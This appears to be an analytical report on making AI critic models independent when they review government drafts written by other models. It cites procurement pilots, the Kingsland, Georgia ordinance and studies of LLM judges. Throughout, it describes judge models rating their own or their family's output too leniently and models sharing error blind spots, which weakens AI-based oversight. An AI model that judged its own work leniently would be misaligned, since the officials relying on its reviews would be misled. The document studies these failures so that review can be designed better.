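# Independence Requirements for AI Systems That Critique Official Drafts

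## What does an AI critic of official drafts do, and what would make it independent?

An AI critic of official drafts is a language model that a government office uses to look for faults in a document before an official approves it. Such a critic is useful because a language model can write official text far faster than the official can read it. Suppose an official has two working days to approve a 200-page regulation, most of it written by a model. Those 16 hours allow a little under five minutes a page, with no time left to look up the statutes the regulation cites or do the rest of the job. So the office gives the draft to a second model and asks what is wrong with it. The model that wrote the draft is called the drafting model, and the second is called the critic model, or critic. How far the official can rely on the critic's list of faults depends partly on how capable the critic is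 and partly on how separate it is from the drafting model.

### From the draft to the list of faults

At a minimum, the critic receives the draft and an instruction to find errors in it. For a 200-page regulation, it also needs the statute that authorises the rule, the existing regulations that the rule amends, the data behind the cost estimates, the public comments that the agency has to answer, and any template the document must follow. With the draft alone, a critic can find that section 40 contradicts section 12, but it cannot determine whether the agency has the legal power to issue either section.

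The US Navy's procurement office has tried this on real documents. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Validating the Quality of DoD Acquisition Packages*, Nangia and Wardwell (2025) describe how staff used NIPR GPT, a government platform for generative AI models. They gave the model the Navy's template for a type of acquisition plan, the rules for filling it in, and a draft plan to check against them. They did the same with "justifications and approvals", the documents in which an office argues for buying without full competition. The researchers compared the model's comments with those of the Navy's own reviewers. The model matched four of the reviewers' five comments on one justification and six of seven on another. *A Bold New Future*, a slide presentation of the same work by Nangia, Wardwell and Mora, puts the match at over 85% and adds that the model raised compliance problems the reviewers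 had not flagged.

In another part of the Navy study, the model received only part of the record, a structured data file for each contract without the attachments. As a result, it listed clauses as possibly missing that could well have been in the attachments, and staff had to check the full contract.

The critic returns a list of problems, and each entry should point to a passage and explain the problem well enough for the official to check it without redoing the analysis. Haroun (2026), in *Augmented Acquisition*, describes a tool of this kind at a US Air Force contracting squadron in Türkiye. Haroun's own company, Eudia, is developing the tool, which gives each finding a citation to the relevant regulation and a plain-language account of the risk. In the 200-page regulation, a good entry might be that section 14 gives small firms 60 days to comply while the preamble promises them 180.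 The official can check that in a minute, whereas a vague entry, such as that the cost analysis may be incomplete, could take a whole afternoon.

Recall and precision measure the quality of such a list. Recall is the share of the real faults that the critic finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real faults. Officials tend to worry about recall because a missed fault goes into law. But if a critic returns forty findings and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them takes nearly seven of the official's sixteen hours, and if precision is low, most of that time is wasted. Ascher (2026) likewise argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that oversight of model output in general means little if staff receive more text than they can evaluate.

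The critic makes no decisions. In the Air Force tool, the contracting officer accepts, modifies or rejects each finding and keeps the legal authority to commit government money. In the Navy, the procurement office reviews a plan or justification before the senior official signs it. The official with the 200-page regulation would probably have a few staff work through the list, discard the mistaken entries and send the rest back to the office that produced the draft. The official then decides whether the corrected text is fit to sign or the deadline has to move. Somebody also has to decide who sees the list first, because if it goes to the office that produced the draft, that office can drop the awkward entries before the official knows of them.

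### Official text that models already write

The Air Force tool reviews documents that people wrote, and the Navy's reviewers were checking submissions from its field offices. Elsewhere a model writes the first draft, and the best-documented case is Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. Steven Hsieh's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026) draws on 1,974 ChatGPT sessions that the city manager, Lee Spell, held on a free account between November 2023 and September 2026. On 23 December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data centre rules from DeKalb County, Georgia, and asked for a new ordinance for Kingsland, which it drafted in under a minute. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the document, including its standards for water and noise, and the city council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March. Before the vote one council member praised the work and admitted not knowing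 who had put it together.

The ordinance had the kind of faults a critic is meant to find. It confined large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland's code has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The city had also held no public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, though Spell maintains that this ordinance may not have needed one. ChatGPT produced a second ordinance, on water backflow, in much the same way. It set a $25 annual registration fee that the city's water superintendent thought should have been a one-time charge.

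By May the city was considering a 90-day suspension of the data centre rules, and the city manager apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight" (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance receives human review, but some of those reviews must have been short. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), some sessions lasted as little as three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda, and an anti-discrimination policy passed four days after a single prompt, with only the contact details changed. A critic with only the drafts might not have done better. It would need the city's code to spot the non-existent zoning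 district, state law and the record of the council's meetings to spot the missing hearing, and probably help from someone who knows how the water department works to spot the wrong fee.

The US Department of Transportation has larger plans. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the department intended to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees the month before, one attendee recalled, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. Another employee understood that staff would proofread the result. Gemini's sample document appeared to lack the actual text of a regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He said "We want good enough," not a perfect rule or even a very good one. A staffer told ProPublica that the department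 had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

Between President Trump's return to office and ProPublica's report about a year later, the department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Whoever approves its rules may soon be in much the same position as the official with 200 pages and two days. Ascher mentions a similar tool at the Treasury that can pick out regulations for repeal and draft regulatory documents, and suggests that agencies could also have models "red-team" their proposals, meaning attack them to find weaknesses.

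Critic models come from research on how people can supervise AI answers that are too hard for them to evaluate unaided. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and people who had its critiques found about 50% more flaws (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to comment on quoted passages of ChatGPT's code, and human contractors kept or rejected each comment (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Neither project tried to keep the critic separate from the writer. Saunders and colleagues expected their critic to have any information the writer had about its mistakes, because the two were one model. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, a saved state of a model in training.

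### Where a critic can depend on the drafting model

An official has the opposite worry, that a critic that knows what the writer knows may also lack the knowledge the writer lacks. Separating the critic from the writer requires deciding what kind of separation is needed, and four terms help distinguish the kinds. The developer is the organisation that trained a model, as Google trained Gemini. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a lineage of architecture, data or training. The Navy team graded some of its acquisition plans with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which belongs to the same family as the Gemini models at the Department of Transportation. The vendor is the company that sells access to a model, and it may not be the developer. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude through Copilot, which has a feature called Critique in which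 Claude reviews a report that GPT wrote. The operator is the office that configures the critic, writes its instructions and receives its findings, which in the Navy study was the procurement staff.

A critic can share any of eight things with the drafting model.

| What the two share | How this looks for the 200-page regulation | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Staff ask for faults in the session that produced the draft, so the critic's input includes all the instructions and reasoning that led to it | A new session |
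| Weights (the numerical values that a model learns in training) | The session is new, but the model is the one that wrote the draft | A different model |
| Family | The critic is a newer or smaller relative of the drafting model | A model from another family |
| Developer | The critic belongs to another family, but the same organisation chose its training data and methods | Another developer's model |
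| Vendor | One company sells access to both models and can change or withdraw both at once | A contract with another company |
| Source documents | Both models work from the same summary of the public comments, mistakes included | The original comments |
| Operator | The office that produced the draft writes the critic's instructions and reads the list first | Another office in charge of the critic |
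| Budget | The office that produced the draft pays for the critic and can stop paying | Money from elsewhere |

Weights, family and developer are nested. A critic from another developer also has different weights and belongs to another family, except when one company has built its model on weights that another company published. No choice of model guarantees the remaining five. Even a critic with different weights may share the drafter's conversation, because an operator can paste the entire drafting session into a rival developer's model and ask for comments.

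Two of the possible arrangements are fresh-session review, in which the drafting model checks its own text in a new session that contains none of the drafting conversation, and cross-developer review, in which a model from another developer checks it. Cross-developer review is stricter about which model does the checking, but what a critic can catch also depends on what it is given to read. For the 200-page regulation, that includes the public comments. Ascher points out that significant comments can number in the thousands and that a court may strike down a rule if the agency fails to respond to them. Suppose the drafting model summarised the comments and left out a serious objection from rural hospitals. A critic from another developer could not notice the omission if it received only the summary, while the drafting model might notice it in a fresh session with the original comments.

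The operator can undo a careful choice of model just as easily. At a meeting in April with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group, Spell learned that Kingsland had passed its data centre ordinance without a hearing. Later that day, he asked ChatGPT to reword a follow-up email to her so that it would not sound as though the city had broken the law. He was asking for help with an email, not for a review, but an official with the same motive could tell a critic to confine itself to minor drafting points, and the critic would probably comply whichever company had trained it. Ascher warns that staff under pressure may steer a model towards the conclusion they want, sometimes without realising it, and recommends that anyone who reviews a model's output also see the prompts behind it.

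Engineers who verify safety-critical software similarly divide independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. The first four rows of the table, and the source documents, concern what the critic can notice and how it tends to judge. Models that share training might make the same mistakes or judge one another's writing too leniently, and only experiments can show whether they do. The operator and the budget concern who can narrow the critic's task, delay it or suppress its findings.

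An agency could have the office that produced the regulation run another developer's critic, using the office's own money and summary of the evidence. Or it could have its inspector general, the internal watchdog of a US agency, put the original documents through a fresh session of the drafting model. An official following a rule that required only an "independent AI review" would not know which of these to choose.

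## Does a model go easier on drafts written by its own family?

An office may check a draft in a fresh session of the model that wrote it, or with a cheaper model from the same family. Either way, it relies on the critic to judge the draft as strictly as it would any other text. In most experiments so far, models have been more lenient with their own output, tending to rate it higher than other judges do. Researchers call this self-preference, or family preference when the output comes from another model in the same family. The size of the effect varies a great deal between models, and a few rate their own output lower than other judges do. Almost all of the evidence comes from models ranking or scoring short answers, and none of it from models reviewing an official draft.

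### Holding the answer fixed

A model that ranks its own answer first among eight unsigned answers may be biased, or its answer may be the best, so counting how often a model votes for itself is not enough to show bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank all the answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the panel as a whole also put Opus 5 first by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B placed its own answer above only 18.8% of its rivals' answers, but its answers were the weakest of the eight, and it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

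The remedy is to take one answer and compare the judges. Ansari and colleagues' main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the outside judges give an answer, minus the rank that its own author gives it:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Here J is the number of judges, and r<sub>kqj</sub> is the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer to question q, with 1 as the best. Suppose a model ranks its own answer second, while the seven other judges rank it 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The others' average is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 places. If all eight judges ranked the answer first, the bias would be zero. A model that ranks its own poor answer sixth when the others rank it seventh has a bias of +1, even though it rarely ranks first.

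### Eight models and 620 clinicians' questions

The questions covered 30 specialties and came from practising US physicians, who had submitted them to a medical search service. The models were two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Each model answered all 620 questions and then served as a judge. The judges saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without names. They scored each answer for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst.

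All eight models favoured their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Average rank of its answers (all judges) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
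| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 73.7% | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 30.2% | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 56.8% | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 59.8% | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol mean that it typically ranked its own answer first or second, while the other seven judges typically ranked it fourth or fifth. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer first almost every time, and the other judges ranked that answer about second on average, so its bias of 0.97 was close to the largest it could have shown. The measure therefore probably understates self-preference in the best model of any group, which is also the model an office is most likely to choose for drafting.

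A strict judge can still favor its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them above nearly all competing answers. Similarly, a critic that finds many faults in its own family's draft may find even more in a draft from another source.

The bias persisted through most of the changes that Ansari and colleagues made to the set-up. When they removed the five criteria and asked for an overall ranking on 100 of the questions, the average bias was 1.26 places. It was positive in every specialty, from 0.91 in radiology to 1.54 in family medicine. Changing the type of task made more difference. In 200 simulated consultations, where each model played a doctor and then ranked the transcripts, the bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 places, about half as large. Applying the headline figure to another kind of document is therefore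 risky.

The study's main weakness is that it uses other models as its reference point. The team had planned a blinded review by physicians but had not finished it when they published. Without that review, the rankings show that a model disagrees with the panel in a consistent direction about its own answers, but not whether the panel is right. Each model also wrote only one answer per question and judged it once.

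### Hiding the author's name

Removing anything that identifies the drafting model before the critic sees the text did not reduce self-preference in Ansari and colleagues' tests. Their main test hid the authors' names and still found a bias of 1.22 places. When they repeated the rankings on 200 of the questions with every author's name shown, the bias was 1.15 places, slightly lower than the 1.24 places with names hidden.

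The models must be responding to something in the text itself. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that style is part of it. When a separate model rewrote both sides' answers in a common style, one small Llama model's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the models no longer preferred their own picks overall.

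The second half of that experiment complicates the advice on names. The researchers told the judges that a selection was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Selections with the first label averaged about 4.9 out of 7 and those with the second about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them, and all ten judges gave higher scores under the first label. Ansari and colleagues had displayed product names, and a model may not connect a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol with itself. So the operator should avoid telling a critic that it wrote the draft, which is easy in a fresh session, but shouldn't expect anonymity to help much. Labelling the draft as another model's work might make the critic stricter, but Chae and colleagues measured scores, which don't show whether a stricter critic finds more real faults or merely makes more complaints.

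### Relatives as judges

An agency that knows about self-preference might have a different model from the same family critique the draft. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested that arrangement with four model families whose weights anyone can download: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge saw its own output. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared all six pairings of the four families' answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 for a win, a half for a tie and 0 for a loss.

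The gap between the average score a judge gives its own family and the average it gives the others is a poor measure of bias, because it mostly reflects the strength of the family's answers. Across the four families, the correlation between the two was 0.95. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers, the strongest of the four, an average of 0.620 and the others 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi answers, the weakest, 0.497 and the others 0.501. These gaps alone don't show that the Qwen judge is biased or that the Yi judge is fair.

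Awuni and colleagues instead held the candidate family fixed, as Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed. Qwen answers averaged 0.544 and Yi answers 0.421 when scored by judges from the other three families, and in each case the family's own judge scored them 0.076 higher. Yi's judge had looked fair because this increase raised a weak family to average. All four judges scored their own family higher, by between 3.4 percentage points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7 and a confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

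Two trained annotators agreed on which answer was better, or that the two tied, in 248 of the comparisons that all four judges made. Adding those verdicts to the statistical model left the family effect about the same, so human judgments of the answers did not explain it.

The 6.7-point lift may be an underestimate because the judges were inconsistent. In 55.4% of pairs, the winner changed when the order of the two answers changed. The researchers counted those pairs as ties, which removes any preference along with the noise. Among the pairs with a consistent verdict, the lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs are a selected subset, and the researchers don't present 21.1 as a corrected figure. The models are also old and fairly small by late-2026 standards.

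Ansari and colleagues found that, among newer models, a family's two judges ranked the family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so it can't isolate the effect of judging a sibling's answer. But if siblings had ranked like outsiders, including them should have cut the effect to roughly half of the 1.22 places found for models judging their own answers. It did not fall at all, so models seem to have favored their sibling's answers nearly as much as their own. An office that swaps the drafting model for its smaller sibling may therefore gain very little.

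It can also be hard to tell from a product's name which other models it is related to. Koyama, Wada and colleagues studied 12 models that write and score image captions in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026). All 12 favoured their own captions, and some related models favoured one another's, which the researchers attributed to reused components and overlapping training data.

### Familiar text

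One explanation for why a model favours text from its own family, even when it doesn't know who wrote it, is that the text is easy for it to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The average of these, called the passage's likelihood, indicates how familiar the passage is to that model. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges gave text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they gave other text.

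When the researchers added likelihood to their statistical model, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because coefficients in this kind of model can shift for technical reasons when a variable is added, and text that is more predictable to a model may also have qualities that merit a higher rating. The likelihoods also covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. A proper test would vary how predictable a passage is while keeping its quality the same, which none of these studies did. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording likelihood as a warning sign, and an office could do that for a draft wherever its critic model exposes the probabilities.

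### People as the reference

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings rather than a panel of models to establish quality. At Amazon Web Services, they collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people rate each one on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models then scored the same answers. A regression predicted each model's score from the human score, the model's general leniency, and two terms that applied only when the answer was its own or came from its family. A positive term meant that the model scored those answers higher than the human scores and its general leniency would predict.

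GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, and judges in the GPT and Claude families also favoured answers from other models in their family. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted, especially on faithfulness, meaning whether an answer sticks to its source material. The human raters saw little difference between the models on faithfulness. If this harshness carried over from scoring to fault-finding, such a critic would waste the official's time on faults that weren't there.

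The effects were small. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and self-preference raised scores by about 0.02, enough to change the order of two close competitors. The human ratings used as a reference were also noisy. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but because most scores were high, much of that agreement could have been due to chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

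The Llama results are at least consistent, since Llama also had the smallest family lift in Awuni and colleagues' experiment. Self-preference seems to vary by model, so an office cannot infer it from the general finding and would have to measure it for the critic it plans to use.

### When the preference is deserved

One objection is that a good model ought to prefer its own work because that work is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. They used comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model they tested as a judge, chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was correct about 97% of the time, so most of its self-preference on those problems was deserved.

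When the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the judge still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they tended to choose their own answer more often. Judges did this considerably less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. An official uses a critic to find mistakes, so a critic that correctly approves 190 pages of a regulation is no use if it also approves the ten that are wrong.

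The fixed-answer designs partly address the objection by subtracting the verdict of other competent judges. If an answer deserves a high rank, those judges should notice too, so the subtraction removes the deserved part. It can also show that a model which seems biased is not favoring itself. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge its answers against those of a Llama model, it awarded itself 52.3% of the wins and the Llama judge awarded it 50.0%, which suggests a slight bias. But a panel of three other models awarded it 54.5%, slightly more than it had awarded itself. The method fails when the model that wrote an answer can judge it better than the panel can. GPT-5.6 Sol might detect merits in its medical answers that seven other models miss, and only the physicians' review could rule that out.

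A more serious difficulty is that most measured self-preference is apparently a failure to tell right answers from wrong ones on hard questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier studies, concentrating on questions that the judge had itself got wrong. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge to vote again. It often voted for that wrong answer too. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference went beyond the preference the judge gave to another model's wrong answer. This excess was larger for some of the bigger models. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers.

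Answer Rank Bias also has this problem. Suppose a model lacks the information that two drugs interact. It leaves the warning out of its answer, and as a judge it doesn't mark the answer down for the omission, while judges with that information do. The formula counts this as a preference for the model's own work, though the model would have been just as lenient with any answer that made the same omission. The official isn't warned about the fault whether the cause is favoritism or missing information, but the remedies differ. Relabeling the draft or rewriting it in a neutral style can only reduce a preference for familiar text. Missing information calls for a critic with different information, and whether another developer's model has it depends on how correlated the two models' errors are.

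### From ranking answers to finding faults

Of these experiments, the one in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) is the closest to a critic's job. Its judges read a text and decided whether it met each of one or more specific requirements. A computer program could check many of these requirements, such as an instruction to use no commas. The researchers counted how often a judge passed a requirement that the text had definitely failed.

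Some judges were over 50% more likely to overlook a failure in a text when they or a related model had written it. On tests of computer code, eight of the twelve judges were significantly more lenient with their own work. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. However, it judged 97% of the tests correctly, so this ratio compares two small numbers. On simple instructions like the one about commas, nearly all the judges were more lenient with their own work, but the difference was clear for only two.

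They also found that the bias was weaker when judges assessed texts against requirements than when judges chose between two texts, so the rankings in the medical study may overstate the problem for a critic that reads one draft. On a set of medical conversations, however, the bias was stronger for requirements about what a text should not contain, and most of what an office asks of a critic takes that form. A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

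Studies of policy and legal text have so far either assumed self-preference or not addressed it. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models write explanatory memoranda for 15 Romanian legislative proposals and used a model to score the results against the official memoranda. Because of earlier findings on self-preference, they had models judge other models' work, which they compared to independent auditing. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which covers policy briefs based on scientific papers, compared a Gemini judge's scores with those of two people on ten sampled cases and found them close. This comparison tests the judge's accuracy but doesn't show whether Gemini would give higher scores to briefs written by Gemini.

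A Polish study gives a reason to doubt even a judge from a different model family. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) covers three models that took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The most advanced of them wrote rulings that could look professional to a non-expert. When another model graded the models' work, its marks differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

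Some experiments have reviewers look for faults, but the studies of self-preference have used scores, ranks and pass marks, so their results can't be converted into a number of faults missed in a 200-page regulation. A judge ranking answers has to place every one, whereas a critic can be lenient by skimming an annex, treating a missing legal power as a drafting point, or stopping after ten findings. A regulation also quotes statutes, follows a template and is partly rewritten by staff, which may make the text less familiar to the critic. Researchers could measure the effect directly by planting the same errors in drafts from two model families and having a critic from each family search both drafts.

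## Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Models from different developers make some different mistakes, but they share many more mistakes than chance would produce. Even an impartial critic misses an error it would have made itself, such as using an outdated definition of "small firm" that both it and the drafting model learned.

### How many errors survive

The number of errors left after the review is

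$$\text{surviving errors} = N \times e \times m$$

where N is the number of claims in the draft, e is the share of them that the drafting model gets wrong, and m is the chance that the critic misses an error, given that the drafting model made it. Say the 200-page regulation contains 1,000 claims that someone could check, such as dates, dollar amounts and statements about what a statute allows. At an error rate of 5%, 50 of them are wrong. If the critic misses 10% of those, 5 errors survive. If shared blind spots raise that to 50%, 25 survive.

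An office could easily underestimate m by testing the critic on a document with planted errors. If the critic missed one in ten, the office might expect five errors to survive in the real draft. But the drafting model's own errors probably cluster where language models in general go wrong. Let s be the share of its errors that the critic would also have made, and suppose the critic misses all of those and 10% of the rest. Then m = s + 0.1(1 − s), which reaches 50% when s is about 44%. The case for using another developer's critic depends on how much doing so lowers s.

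A more accurate drafting model also helps. If it gets 1% of 1,000 claims wrong, even a critic that misses half of the 10 errors leaves only five.

### Wrong answers in common

Most of the evidence on this question comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can see whether two models picked the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared a sample of those ratings with ratings they made themselves.

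When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random guessing would have produced a match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guessing.

The 60% leaves out every question that one model got wrong and the other got right, the cases where a critic is useful, so it is not the chance that a critic misses an error. Kim and colleagues also calculated how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong. For models of average accuracy from different companies, this was about 24% on both leaderboards. But that figure includes questions that only the critic got wrong, so it is too low to use as s.

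Combining the two HELM figures gives a rough estimate. Suppose both models have error rate e and give the same wrong answer on a share x of all questions. Then both are wrong on x/0.60 of the questions, and at least one is wrong on 2e − x/0.60. If x is 24% of that second quantity, then x ≈ 0.34e, so the critic would repeat about a third of the drafting model's errors. With s at 0.34, m is about 41%, and roughly 20 of the regulation's 50 errors remain. I would not put much weight on the exact number, since it combines averages over very different pairs of models.

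The models also answered each question without a claim or source text to consult, whereas a critic sees the draft's claim and, ideally, the statute behind it. This context could help the critic notice an error it would otherwise have made.

Models from the same company were only modestly more likely to agree on shared errors. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions, and a shared base architecture added another 7.6. The company effect was 2.2 points on HELM and too small to distinguish from zero on the résumés. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on about 14 points more of their shared errors, even if they came from different companies. An office that drafts with the best model available and uses a rival developer's best model as critic is therefore likely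 to get two models that make many of the same mistakes. The final draft may still contain fewer errors, because the better drafting model makes fewer.

Models from different vendors can make nearly identical mistakes. In the HELM data, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Two Llama models known to share a base agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models, and nobody has shown that one is a resold or adapted copy of the other. Whatever the explanation, an office that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

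Accurate models could look alike simply because they are both usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Here c<sub>obs</sub> is how often the two models agree, and c<sub>exp</sub> is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.1)/3, or 81.3%, of them. If the two models being compared have that accuracy and agree on 87%, their score is about 0.30. The full version uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options instead of single answers.

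Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same band from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Goel and colleagues also ran a test closer to a critic's work, in which nine models marked other models' free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The result is a correlation, though, and the researchers had no way to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its capability.

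### Newer models, and more of them

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same questions, and a correlation of 0 means that their failures are unrelated. On a mixture of four tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.46 for pairs from different families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

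Those gaps are much smaller than the gap between asking the same model again and asking a different one. In another of Chen's experiments, repeated answers from a single model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 among six different models of similar accuracy. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for 15 small models on estimation problems, 0.91 compared with 0.59, and no clear difference between models of the same family and others. So most of the reduction in shared errors may come from having any other model of similar quality critique the draft, and little from requiring a different developer. Even if another model from the same developer shares the drafting model's favouritism, it could still catch errors that a new session of the drafting model would miss.

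Multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together on open-ended work. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in both forms. With the options shown, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same ten questions. Some of that difference comes from lucky guesses, which only the options allow, and the models that failed together need not have given the same wrong answer. But a critic reviewing a draft has no answer options to choose from, so the open-ended results are more relevant. On 330 open-ended mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's larger pool failed on the same 17.

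Would several critics solve the problem? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items carried labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

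$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Differences in item difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

When all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were reports of a contradiction where most people had seen none. This is a concern for official drafts, because finding contradictions between sections is one of a critic's main jobs. Three critics from three developers could all wrongly report that section 40 contradicts section 12. However, Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" were defensible minority readings.

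Models from different developers may share errors even more in forecasting, which a regulation's cost estimates depend on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically among human forecasters. Those models are now old, but a second model's agreement with a cost forecast looks like weak evidence that the forecast is sound.

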